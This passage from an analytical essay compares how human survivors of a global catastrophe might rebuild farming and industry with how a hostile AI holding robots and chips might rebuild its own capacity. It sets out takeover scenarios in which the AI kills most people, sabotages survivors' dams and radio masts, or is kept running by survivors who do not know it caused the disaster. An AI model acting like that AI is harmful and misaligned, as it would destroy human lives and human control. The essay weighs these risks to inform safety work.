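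### From farming back to industry

Enough food would prevent extinction but would not restore civilisation. In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) describes an unrecoverable collapse as a world locked into having no civilisation, and counts it as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. In *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), his example is a permanent return to life before agriculture. Both definitions require the loss to be permanent.

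In a draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez tried to estimate how long recovery would take. She published it more than two years later with a warning that parts were likely to be substantially wrong. The draft covers a very bad case, in which everyone who remembers industrial society has died and their descendants live by hunting and gathering.

She expects farming to return quickly, because people in several parts of the world invented it independently once the climate had settled after the last ice age. The return of industry is harder to predict, because the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China came close to having one, which would suggest that one was likely sooner or later. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention.

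Rodriguez therefore starts with two estimates of how long people would need, on average, to get from farming to industry. They would need about 10,000 years if an industrial revolution had a 50% chance of happening by the time it did, or about 90,000 if Britain was lucky and the chance was only 10%. She then estimates how much faster survivors could industrialize the second time.

| What would differ | Effect on the speed of recovery |
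|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times faster. It would take 100 to 3,700 years from the first starting point and 1,000 to 33,000 years from the second.

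Most of the speed comes from the institutions and values she expects to survive, such as property rights and the scientific method. She calls this part of the estimate very speculative. Without it, the remaining factors multiply to between about 0.5 and 9, and the first range becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. People who had forgotten industry might also have forgotten the institutions that went with it.

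Her case for the remaining factors is more concrete. Survivors would find scrap metal, engines and books. The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Some 80,000 of them are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries. Survivors could also still mine coal, since a single surface mine in the United States produced about twice as much in 2018 as all of Great Britain did in 1850. She thinks there are enough resources for one recovery, or even a few, but is less sure about many.

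Knowledge can disappear even when examples remain. Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for centuries without being able to make the material, and islanders in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes. In a small population, few pupils become better than their teachers, so skills tend to decline with each generation. Books would slow the decline but could not replace tacit knowledge.

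Rodriguez estimates the chance of eventual recovery at 97% to 99.99%, using the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate natural extinction risk. With a much more pessimistic estimate of that risk, the chance could be as low as 32%. Neither figure accounts for a hostile AI or new weapons. By the time she published the draft, she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than the draft suggests, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

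One reader thought Rodriguez's timescales were too long, and expected that in many collapse scenarios survivors would be well into twentieth-century technology within ten years. This is more plausible if engineers and farmers survive together in a region with little damage. The same reader worried that fighting might kill most of the people who would want to read the books and rebuild. The first decade could therefore matter more than the following thousand years, because people who restored some industry in that decade would avoid the case Rodriguez describes.

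### What each side would need

Survivors and a damaged AI would both have to replace what they used up, but people could begin with much less. They need food, clean water and shelter, and they can heal and have children without a factory. Rodriguez suggests producing local power with water wheels, windmills and generators made from car parts. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators from scavenged alternators. Researchers also fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year.

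One such windmill would give 100 households about 500 kilowatt-hours each a year, enough for lights, a radio and perhaps a small refrigerator. If each data-centre chip draws one kilowatt, the same power would run only five copies of Byrnes's one-chip AI. Shulman's 1,000-chip model would need about 175 windmills.

People also benefit from partial successes. A badly made plough is better than no plough, and a crude kiln can make the bricks for a better one. Robots can make some progress in the same way, for example by repairing one another with salvaged parts, but they can't make new chips until they can carry out every essential step of chip production.

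The AI's one great advantage would be that its copies would still have all their engineering knowledge after 30 years, while the survivors' children might know much less than their parents. But that knowledge would last only as long as the AI's hardware, and a village that could feed itself could outlast the hardware.

### Which recovery would come first

Suppose that 800,000 people survive and their number grows by 2% a year, while an AI starts with 1,000 robots that each build 0.5 new ones a year, as in the earlier example of an industrial seed. If 30% of the robots wear out each year, robots outnumber people after about 41 years. If 60% wear out each year, the number of robots shrinks, so people would recover first even if their population grew slowly.

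To recover, people would have to grow enough food and make their own tools and power locally, while the AI would have to replace its robots and chips faster than they fail. The likely result depends on what each side has left.

| After the attack | People | The AI | Which recovers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millions survive and the AI has no robots | Farming never stops in some regions | Stops at the first fault that needs hands | People |
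| Millions survive and the AI has a few robots and many spare chips | The same, unless the AI interferes | May run for decades without being able to make chips | Probably people |
| A few thousand scattered people survive and the AI has thousands of robots that can copy themselves | More likely than not to die out | Grows for as long as it can find or make chips | Probably the AI |
| Nobody survives and robots wear out faster than the AI can build them | No recovery | Eventually stops | Neither |

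A destroy-only AI today would be in the first situation or close to it. It would need to kill almost everyone to prevent humanity from recovering, but the more people it killed, the less help it would have with its own recovery.

People would be less secure in the second situation than they appear. An AI with a few robots might sabotage a dam or a radio mast whenever survivors built one, and could keep them from rebuilding anything larger than a village for as long as its chips lasted. But survivors could smash its solar panels.

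Survivors who did not know that the AI had caused the disaster might also choose to keep it running. An AI that could diagnose illnesses and explain how to make fertiliser would be more useful to them than a library, and they might bring it solar panels and spare parts in return for advice. Humanity and the AI would then recover together, and the AI could regain human labour without threatening anyone. Rodriguez's estimates leave out this possibility, which could make industry return much faster but leave humans with much less control over it.

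Even where people clearly recover first, scattered farming villages could not steer their future together until they regained contact. Rodriguez thinks survivors could use radio fairly early by repairing old sets or making new ones, as prisoners of war did with razor blades and pencils. A working radio network might therefore be one of the first signs that a collapse would not be permanent.

### Evidence that would settle it

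Governments could test the estimates of crop losses by paying farmers in several districts to work for three or four seasons without fuel, manufactured fertiliser or electricity, with ordinary food supplies available in case the harvest failed. Researchers could then compare the yields with the model's predictions and see how quickly farmers who had always used machines learned to do without them. If yields kept falling after the second season, a long famine would be more likely than the model implies.

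A test of rebuilding would need people without specialist training. Organisers could give a few hundred volunteers a public library, a scrapyard and a year's food, and ask them to produce clean water, tools and electricity. *The Knowledge* explains how to do much of this, but someone would have to test how often people succeed. Repeating the trial with volunteers taught by the first group would be especially useful, because it would show how much skill is lost when it is passed on.

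Whether a disease could cause human extinction depends most on how many communities could isolate themselves before it arrived and then live without outside supplies. Public health agencies could count the islands and remote settlements with enough food, fuel and medicine to do this, and run exercises to see how soon these communities would close their borders. If a few dozen could hold out for two years, extinction through RAND's pandemic scenario would be much harder to achieve.

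Engineers could test whether the AI could maintain its robots by giving it a workshop, a fixed number of robots and only salvaged parts. They would record whether the robots built working replacements faster than existing ones broke down, and which part ran out first. If the robot population shrank in every trial, the AI would grow weaker the longer human survivors held out. If it grew, the engineers should repeat the trial without salvaged factory-made chips.
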